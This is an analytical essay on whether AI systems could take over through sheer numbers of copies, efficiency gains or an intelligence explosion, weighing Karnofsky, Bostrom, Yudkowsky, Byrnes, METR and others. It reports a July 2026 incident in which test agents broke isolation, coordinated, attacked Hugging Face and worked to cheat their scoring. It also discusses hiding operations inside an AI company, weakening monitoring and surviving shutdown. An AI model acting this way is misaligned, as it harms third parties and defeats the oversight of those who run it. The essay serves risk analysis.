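Karnofsky's argument applies even to AI that is no cleverer than people, because it relies on training a model taking far more computation than running it. He imagines that in about 2036 somebody trains the first AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely. Using estimates from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train this AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times as many workers as Intel or Google employs, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could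 earn money and rent more hardware, and their numbers might reach billions.

The calculation is a division:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the compute used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds).

Training efficiency and running efficiency have opposite effects on the number of copies a developer can run. If a better method cuts the compute needed to run each copy to a tenth, the developer can run 3.2 billion copies instead of 320 million. If it cuts the compute needed for training to a tenth instead, and the developer owns only as much hardware as training requires, the developer can run only 32 million. More efficient training would put human-level AI within reach of more developers, but each of them might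 start with fewer copies.

Large developers already own or rent far more hardware than one training run needs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the price assumed earlier for chip time, that could have paid for about nine million copies running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the whole quarter.

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, finds his conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on such large numbers of copies. If ten million copies would be enough to win, another 300 million would not change whether a takeover is possible, though they would give the AI systems more room for mistakes.

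### What a hundredfold gain in efficiency changes

Suppose a company has a cluster that performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second and runs a million copies of an AI, each using 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Its engineers then cut the computation each copy needs to a hundredth without reducing its performance. The company can now run 100 million copies on the same cluster, or the same million on 1% of it. The table assumes chips that deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and draw a kilowatt each, including cooling.

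| | FLOP per second per copy | Copies | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 10¹⁴ | 1 million | 250,000 | 250 megawatts |
| After, using the whole cluster | 10¹² | 100 million | 250,000 | 250 megawatts |
| After, with the same number of copies | 10¹² | 1 million | 2,500 | 2.5 megawatts |

If a takeover needed 50 million copies of an AI, the new method would make it possible, but so would keeping the old method and buying 49 more clusters. Whether the takeover is possible depends on the total number of copies, and efficiency is one way to increase that number.

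If a takeover needed only a million copies, it was already possible before the gain, but the gain would still change who could run that many and who would notice. Before the gain, running them took a site that draws 250 megawatts, about as much electricity as 200,000 American homes use. Few organisations can build one, and they can't do it without the power company knowing. After the gain, it would take 2,500 chips, which thousands of companies could afford, and the building that held them might use no more power than a large hospital.

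The gain also makes the AI harder to switch off. Suppose the cluster is split evenly between 100 sites and the authorities shut down 99 of them. The last site can run only 10,000 copies with the old method, far below the million a takeover would need, but it can run the full million with the new one.

Karnofsky thinks that people's ability to unplug the servers would hinder the AI systems but shouldn't be much comfort. The AI systems might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or might appear to work for a company while using its servers for their own ends. He adds that a huge population of AI systems could fit in a fairly small space, perhaps underground.

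This last claim depends heavily on efficiency. A hundred million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need 25 million chips and 25 gigawatts, the output of about 25 large nuclear reactors, which nobody could hide. Even after the hundredfold gain, they would need 250 megawatts. They would fit in an ordinary building only after a second hundredfold gain. Inefficient AI systems would do better to stay in their owner's data centre and conceal what they were doing there.

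### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a mind to far exceed human abilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it improves if it gains more members or better organisation.
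- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

The guide compares them to improvements in a baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is best suited to, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind, for instance, could do centuries of research in a few years and use it to design a mind that thinks better. A large enough population of ordinary minds might do the same research by dividing it up.

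People might be able to intervene while a population of human-level copies is designing a better mind. If the design took ten years, the population would be much less dangerous in the first year than its indirect reach suggests. If it took ten days, the difference between direct and indirect reach would hardly matter to anyone defending against the population.

A developer can use a gain in efficiency to increase the speed, number or quality of AI minds, but the effects on speed and number are easier to predict. With the hundredfold gain in the example, the developer could run 100 times as many copies. If the calculations could run fast enough in sequence, it could instead run a million copies that each did a year's thinking in under four days. It might also run a larger model that thinks better, but nobody knows how much better, and the guide points out that it isn't even clear what multiplying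 the quality of a mind by ten would mean.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on better thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put more weight on quality in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligent AI to beat humanity mainly because it would understand the world better and find strategies that people hadn't thought of. A weak chess player can't predict Stockfish's moves, but can confidently predict that Stockfish will win. Similarly, they argue, people can't say exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and this shouldn't reassure anyone. The Aztecs who saw Spanish ships arrive had no way to foresee that the Spanish carried guns.

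The Aztec example probably supports Karnofsky's argument better than Yudkowsky and Soares's. Hernán Cortés set out with only hundreds of Spanish soldiers, but tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought with him, and a smallpox epidemic killed many of the defenders. Guns and ships helped him, but numbers and alliances probably mattered more.

Both arguments concern total capability, but they fail under different conditions. If chips became scarce, or governments could reliably shut most of them down, Karnofsky's population of AIs would shrink, but a single system that thought far better than any person might still take over. If luck and missing information decided most contests, so that minds much better than the best human ones gained little advantage, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would lose most of its force, while Karnofsky's would be unaffected.

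Karnofsky's argument is easier to check than the argument from quality, because people know roughly what a hundred million skilled workers can do and anyone can redo the division. A defender of the argument from quality has to claim that a better mind would find a winning strategy, without saying what that strategy is. This claim is reasonable in chess, where Stockfish has a long record of wins and both sides start with equal pieces, but it is less secure in a conflict where humans start with control of all the power stations.

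### When can many weaker minds replace a better one?

Karnofsky's copies could make up for a lack of brilliance better in some kinds of work than in others. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a group can match a faster mind only if it can divide the task into parts that its members can do at the same time. The group also spends effort on communication. A person who works ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one would.

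A large organisation can prepare for an emergency better than any one person can, but its members can rarely all think together during one. The guide gives the example of a shoplifter taking chewing gum from a Target store. An employee may try to stop the thief, but the company's thousands of other employees can help only through procedures they set up beforehand. AI copies would have the same difficulty in a fast-moving conflict, though they could probably exchange messages much faster than a company's staff.

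A 1999 chess game provided a test with people. Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 opponents, who had a day to vote on each move. He won after 62 moves, but said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. The crowd did so well partly because many voters followed the recommendations of a few young experts, which 50,000 copies of one average player would not have had.

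Adding more minds to research may also bring diminishing returns, which matters if a takeover would require inventing something. A commenter on the guide estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. The commenter attributed the fall to how science is organised, since scientists can read only a tiny part of what others publish. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and that in their own research on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, each experiment had to be far more complicated than the last.

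AI copies might avoid the problem if the first commenter is right, because they can read much more than a person and share what they find. But if the physicist is right, a hundred million copies would face the same increasingly difficult experiments, and each additional copy would help less.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their few smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. A million copies with the same goals may have less to argue about than a million people would, which would be an advantage for the group. But the copies also share their errors, so a defence that works against one copy may work against all the others.

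### What about 1,200 agents did in July 2026

Until recently, Karnofsky's assumption that separate AI systems would work together was mostly speculation. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what they did between 7 and 13 July. Many had mistakenly received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

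The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files. They reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which others often divided up further. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or indirectly. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or telling others to stop.

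This is good evidence that AI agents can achieve more when they are numerous and coordinate. The agents organised themselves within days, without anyone telling them to. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators and the source of Karnofsky's estimates, was surprised by how many there were and how willing they were to help one another. She notes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they didn't free-ride on each other's work.

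The incident also shows that a large group of agents can fail to correct a shared mistake. The agents believed the scoring would include a certain check, and they worked hard to get around it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without this work. Over a thousand agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting the mistake.

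The attack also took little hardware, since seven hundred agents is less than a thousandth of the million copies in the worked example. All of the agents were running on behalf of OpenAI, which could in principle inspect everything they did, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know they were attacking Hugging Face. Activity inside a data centre can therefore go unnoticed even when the data centre itself is easy to find.

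Cotra wrote that, compared with cases of AI cheating from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived people. The percentage does not measure how close the agents came to outmatching human defences.

She worries that later agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could recruit the company's newer models and weaken its monitoring while the company handed them more and more of its work. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. She thought agents could probably set up such an operation within six months. One reader asked how an actual takeover would happen, and doubted that most of the possible mechanisms, such as advanced nanotechnology or a robot uprising,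 would be available so soon. Another reader thought she was predicting only the hidden operation within six months, which seems the better reading.

Efficiency hardly matters on Cotra's route, because the company would supply the chips and pay for the electricity. The agents would need to avoid detection, but their hardware wouldn't need to fit into a small building. The July incident is much weaker evidence about whether agents could keep running after their operator discovered them and tried to stop them.

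### Does power come from intelligence or from authority?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that people who worry about superintelligence misunderstand where power comes from. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's. The most powerful people are clever, but they aren't the best at abstract reasoning, and physicists don't run the world. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority.

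Developers are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding. Patel doubts that skill at these tasks is closely related to power, though he accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and ambitions. He thinks intelligence matters more for the power of groups than of individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, which he thinks is more likely than one AI outwitting the world.

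A commenter replied that people need leaders and institutions because their abilities and goals differ. An AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's skill with people, and thousands of its copies could cooperate without having to win each other's trust.

Patel's objection works well against the idea of a single system that gains control through brilliance alone. It works less well against Karnofsky's argument, which already relies on a large group working together. The July incident partly supports the commenter, since hundreds of agents took on work from a coordinator that nobody had appointed. But those agents had a common interest in passing the test. The incident doesn't show that people would obey an AI, and a takeover would probably need many people either to help or to stand aside.

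Patel's automated companies could also acquire a lot of power without any attack. Efficiency matters more on this route than on Cotra's. Suppose a human accountant charges $50 an hour and an AI can do the same work for $45. Some firms will switch, but many won't bother. If the AI's price falls to 50 cents, nearly all of them will switch, and they will find new work for it too. As AI gets cheaper, firms will give it more jobs, and with those jobs more access to bank accounts and equipment and more decisions to make. The firms can take that authority back as long as they can still operate without the AI. Once they can't, the AI may have passed the threshold even though nobody decided to let it.

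### Superintelligence on a gaming computer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that a future kind of AI will need so little hardware that most of these routes won't matter. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that today's language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence", and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. His evidence is that the human brain's design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain. He concludes that a comparable learning algorithm must be possible, even though nobody yet understands how the brain's algorithm works.

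Byrnes guesses that such an AI could think as well and as fast as a person on about one gaming graphics chip. A high-end gaming chip can do roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so running a copy would take about as much computation as in the worked example before the efficiency gain. But he expects training to take far less, only a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. One of the largest models of that year, Google's PaLM, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One gaming chip could do a thousandth of that in about 290 days, and 20 chips could do it in about two weeks.

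If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once the method was known, and monitoring giant data centres would help only a little. He also thinks that once the new kind of AI could do anything impressive, developers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. That might take two years at most, so superintelligence could arrive before anyone had put the new AI to use. It would lack the kind of authority Patel describes, but it would find "free energy", Byrnes's term for opportunities that nobody has yet used or closed off, such as poorly secured chips and easy profits.

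Efficiency therefore increases an AI's potential numbers in two ways:

copies that could run = hardware the AI can use ÷ compute per copy

A more efficient AI needs less compute per copy and can run on more of the world's hardware. A model that needs a rack of specialised chips can run only in a data centre, while one that fits on a gaming chip can run in millions of homes and offices if it can get access to the computers there. The total-power thesis still holds, but the relevant total includes hardware the AI could acquire as well as what its developer owns.

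In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the amount of computation the brain does is a good upper limit on what human-level AI would need. This seems right about what is possible, though estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain. It is weaker evidence about what people will build first. The same article mentions the opposing view that the earliest human-level AI will barely run on the world's biggest clusters, and that this matters more than how efficient it becomes later. Early versions of a technology are often wasteful. If the first human-level AI is too, large companies and their governments would have some time to react before the hardware requirements fell.

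A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* similarly argues that developers would have a weaker version of the new AI before a complete one, and might combine it with language models, so its arrival could look like a continuation of existing trends. Byrnes answers that most of the work is in making the AI useful at all. A program like AlphaZero, which learns from scratch, is hard to get to the level of a skilled human, but needs little more work to go far beyond it. Another reader accepts that AI could become much more efficient, but thinks Byrnes's more controversial claims rest on his intuition. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, by an engineer with experience in neuroscience and graphics chips, concludes that a very fast rise to superintelligence is possible but unlikely.

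Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools and not to find the new method by themselves. That forecast looks doubtful after the mathematical results of late 2026. Byrnes said he wasn't sure it would matter who made the discovery, since the danger would begin after it. But language models that can find such a method may also be able to help people defend against what it produces, and he gives that possibility too little weight.

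## Could gains in efficiency alone produce an intelligence explosion?

Byrnes expects superintelligence within about two years of the first impressive results, and some forecasters expect it within months. Nearly all the improvement in so short a time has to come from better methods, because chip factories take years to build and a large data centre usually takes more than a year. If a company's compute (C) grows fourfold a year, it grows only 1.4-fold in three months. For effective compute (E = A × C) to rise a thousandfold in those three months, algorithmic efficiency (A) would have to rise about 700-fold.

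Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a runaway process in which AI systems find better methods, these make AI more capable or more numerous on the same chips, and the improved AI finds further methods sooner. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes this as faster and harder to govern than an explosion that needs new chips and factories. A takeover requires enough total capability from any source, but in a software intelligence explosion almost all the gains in capability would come from efficiency.

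### Good's thesis and returns on reinvestment

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Gains in efficiency alone might not produce an intelligence explosion, because each machine could find it harder to improve on itself than the last one did. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the outcome depends on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is how much additional thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

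He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. But about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction couldn't have sustained itself. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

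New chip factories are rather like the delayed neutrons. AI progress might need new factories to sustain itself, in which case it could go no faster than people can build them. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, an AI gets high returns without waiting for factories, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing servers. Using more servers isn't a gain in efficiency, and the supply of servers is limited, so in the short term only better software could keep the process going.

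Yudkowsky also describes a "fizzle", in which the returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose a million units of work produce log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 units of extra ability. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the total work to 1,000,006 units, which produce 6.000003 units of extra ability. In a middle scenario, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking and economic growth speeds up, but no single AI gets far ahead of the others.

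Yudkowsky's case for the explosion rests partly on human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to make the previous big step. Like Byrnes, he points out that humans invented farming and science without redesigning their brains. An AI could also use its discoveries to improve its own mind. This evidence is suggestive, but an improvement that was easy to reach by natural selection may be hard for a programmer to make. Yudkowsky himself presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

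### Why 1 is the threshold for r

Later models use a parameter called r to measure the returns:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Here r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which are mainly researchers' work and compute for experiments. Both rates are logarithmic, so r is 1 if efficiency and inputs both triple each year, and 2 if efficiency rises ninefold while inputs triple. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an equivalent description, in which doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

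Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research it does each month. Growth then speeds up or slows down for the following reasons:

1. To double efficiency, the total research done so far must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one.
3. After each doubling, the AI does research twice as fast.
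4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the previous one.

With an r of 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, but the AI works only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. With an r of 2, each doubling needs only 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. The six months for the first doubling in the table is an assumption.

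| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 1.7 years |

If r stayed at 2, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into less than 21 months. No real process can do that, so r must eventually fall. An r above 1 also doesn't guarantee what people would call an explosion. With an r of 1.2, progress over the first two years is only a little faster than steady exponential growth.

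*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reviews estimates of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. If AI does the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, and the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Most of them rely on efficiency growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI now guesses that it grows about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. If inputs triple over the same year, a tenfold gain makes r about 2.1.

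AI does not yet do all the research, though, so r alone doesn't settle whether progress is feeding on itself today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply it by two other quantities:

r × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale the last quantity is about 6.5, and they take r to be 1. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the index must make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They estimate from engineers' own reports that each point has added roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 6.5 by 9% gives about 0.6, which is below the required 1, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its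 own acceleration in September 2026, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is sensitive to the value of r. An r of 2.1 would raise the product to about 1.2, above the threshold. But research inputs may have grown much more than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for either growth rate.

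### Davidson on gains that depend on scale

Some of the measured growth in efficiency may also have come from larger training runs, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggested. That part would disappear if the supply of chips were fixed. Epoch AI thinks existing models of an intelligence explosion overlook this and so overstate what research effort alone can do. After weighing this problem against the faster growth in efficiency, Epoch AI considers an explosion less likely than it did before, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year.

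In a November 2026 reply, Davidson illustrates the problem with "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of a model for each token. In his invented figures, it improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in one of 10²⁵ FLOP. If researchers discover the design while training runs are small, someone who measures its value after runs have become large will credit it with a fourfold gain. Researchers limited to small runs would have gained only 10%.

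Davidson agrees that this makes an explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small because of how AI companies probably measure their progress. In his example of a company that triples its training compute in a year, holding compute fixed lowers the measured gain only from about 3.3 to 2.5.

The difference is much smaller than in the first example because the company compares this year's methods with last year's, not with those of a decade ago. If both years' models use mixture of experts, its growing advantage applies to both and cancels out. Growth in compute inflates the measured gains only for techniques discovered during the year. If the company measures every few months, compute grows even less between measurements and the distortion shrinks further. Davidson concludes that scale-dependent methods probably would not significantly slow an explosion, and he asks companies to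 publish the figures that would settle the question.

His explanation of the cancellation is convincing, but a small correction can still matter if r is close to 1. If research inputs tripled in the year of his example, correcting the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers r from about 1.1 to about 0.83, which turns an accelerating process into a fading one. If the measured gain were tenfold and shrank by the same proportion, r would fall only from 2.1 to 1.8. His conclusion is therefore safe if companies really are making the tenfold yearly gains he has heard rumoured, but much less safe if their gains are closer to threefold.

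A company starting with today's chips can also do training runs that were impossible a few years ago, and at that scale it may find methods that nobody could have recognised before. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats these methods as part of a plausible argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of one's model.

### Experiments also need compute

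AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips would still need compute to test their ideas. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable ideas have to be tested at large scale. His team added three well-known techniques to a small language model of 165 million parameters, and together these cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.5. By his estimate, the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain, but only at large scale. He infers that methods that need large scale to show their benefits account for perhaps 99% of past gains, and that AI researchers would struggle to find more of them without a lot of compute.

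A commenter on the version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* posted on the forum LessWrong pointed out a weakness in its experiments. The team tested only one technique that counted as dependent on scale, and its purpose is to make a finished model cheaper to run. The team instead measured whether it reduced the model's error in training. The experiments therefore show that some techniques help small models, but provide little evidence on whether the best techniques require large ones.

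Davidson had made a different objection, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hadn't slowed even though few organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top-end chips. That seems right, but a company in the middle of a software explosion would still own those chips. It would have difficulty running enough of these experiments to keep up with its AI researchers' ideas.

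Experiments already use most of the available research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Tadepalli used a formula that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute an exponent of 0.45. Under this formula, ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress only 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. A doubling of efficiency in the earlier model would then make research 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and growth would accelerate only if r were above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8.

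That threshold is uncertain because nobody knows how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments. The threshold is lower if better planning lets AI researchers skip most unsuccessful experiments, but extra labour might soon add almost nothing if every new idea needs a large test. An attempt to estimate how well thinking substitutes for experiments from companies' past spending was inconclusive.

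### When AI improves only part of the work

Even with plenty of compute for experiments, AI may be better at improving some parts of model training than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows the consequence with two processes, both of them necessary, whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose A starts at 1 and each process takes half the compute at first. Then A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The table shows what happens if AI improves only the second process.

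| Improvement in the second process | A₁ | A₂ | Overall efficiency, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 2 | 20 | 1.82 |
| 100-fold | 2 | 200 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | 2 |

As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't improve limits the whole. A second tenfold improvement would add less than 10% to overall efficiency, though somebody who saw only the first might expect an explosion. The paper calls this short-lived gain a "growth spurt". A stall need not be permanent. If AI then learned to improve the first process tenfold as well, overall efficiency would jump from 1.98 to about 18.

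Some processes can also yield only limited gains. If a program uses half of a chip's maximum speed, better programming can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which require expensive training runs to test. Early successes may therefore come disproportionately from the processes that will reach their limits first.

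Better algorithms may also improve AI unevenly. An AI could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at persuading people or running a factory. The feedback loop needs only the first ability, so it could accelerate even if the AI's other abilities improved slowly. That slow improvement would do little to reduce some threats, because an AI that excels at improving programs may well excel at breaking into them.

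### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how far the feedback has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

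METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it may not reflect progress on messier work.

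Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. This makes better methods or data the likely explanation. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, an estimate Tadepalli disputes, but METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR also found no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders would need these redacted parts most to judge whether r is above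 1.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping if METR's assessment is right. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, and better methods and extra compute normally contribute equally to progress, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

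She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding new methods, so labour must speed up by the square of this figure, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easier discoveries are made first, she raises her guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. By this reasoning, AI has made researchers ten times as fast but the company's overall progress only twice as fast, which shows how strong the compute bottleneck already is. But Cotra stresses that the speed-up could compound quickly, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

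In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a less dramatic explanation, which is that Anthropic may have been getting the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models show a similar jump about a year later.

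If Anthropic was catching up on one technique, its progress should continue at the new rate or slow down, but if AI is feeding back strongly into research, the rate should keep rising. One doubling in speed is consistent with both explanations. It also doesn't show that r is above 1, since AI's help could raise the rate for a while before diminishing returns set in. Anthropic was also buying a great deal of hardware during this period, so its experience doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

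Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met if the company either observes or expects AI-driven progress at twice the old rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-driven progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

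### A different report from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

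The contrast with Anthropic may be real, since two companies can organise their research differently and be short of different resources. It could also reflect how progress was measured, because each company has its own index and DeepMind was reporting on itself. DeepMind's account also changed within weeks. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International. Still, DeepMind's October figures show that AI can write most of a company's code without clearly speeding up its progress.

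### Is the brain already near the physical limit?

Some sceptics think even a strong feedback loop would soon run out of possible improvements. The engineer Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the human brain is already close to the physical limits for a computer of its kind. If so, AI hardware cannot become much more efficient than a brain, and an AI that reached human level on brain-like hardware would have little room left to improve.

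The brain looks very wasteful of energy at first sight. The physical minimum for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts, and on one common estimate its synapses, the connections between its cells, perform 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 70 million times the minimum.

Cannell thinks this is the wrong comparison. A synapse handles a graded signal, which carries many bits, and making any operation reliable takes far more than the minimum energy. The brain also has to carry signals along its wiring, which he considers one of its largest uses of energy. Once he allows for all this, nearly the whole gap disappears.

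*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's figure for the energy used by wiring. The figure assumes a way of moving signals that uses some energy in each short stretch of wire. Other ways of carrying a signal can lose much less over the same distance, so the figure applies only to one type of technology. This is a good objection to the claim that physics sets a strict limit, but engineers would still have to build something better, which would take longer than a few months.

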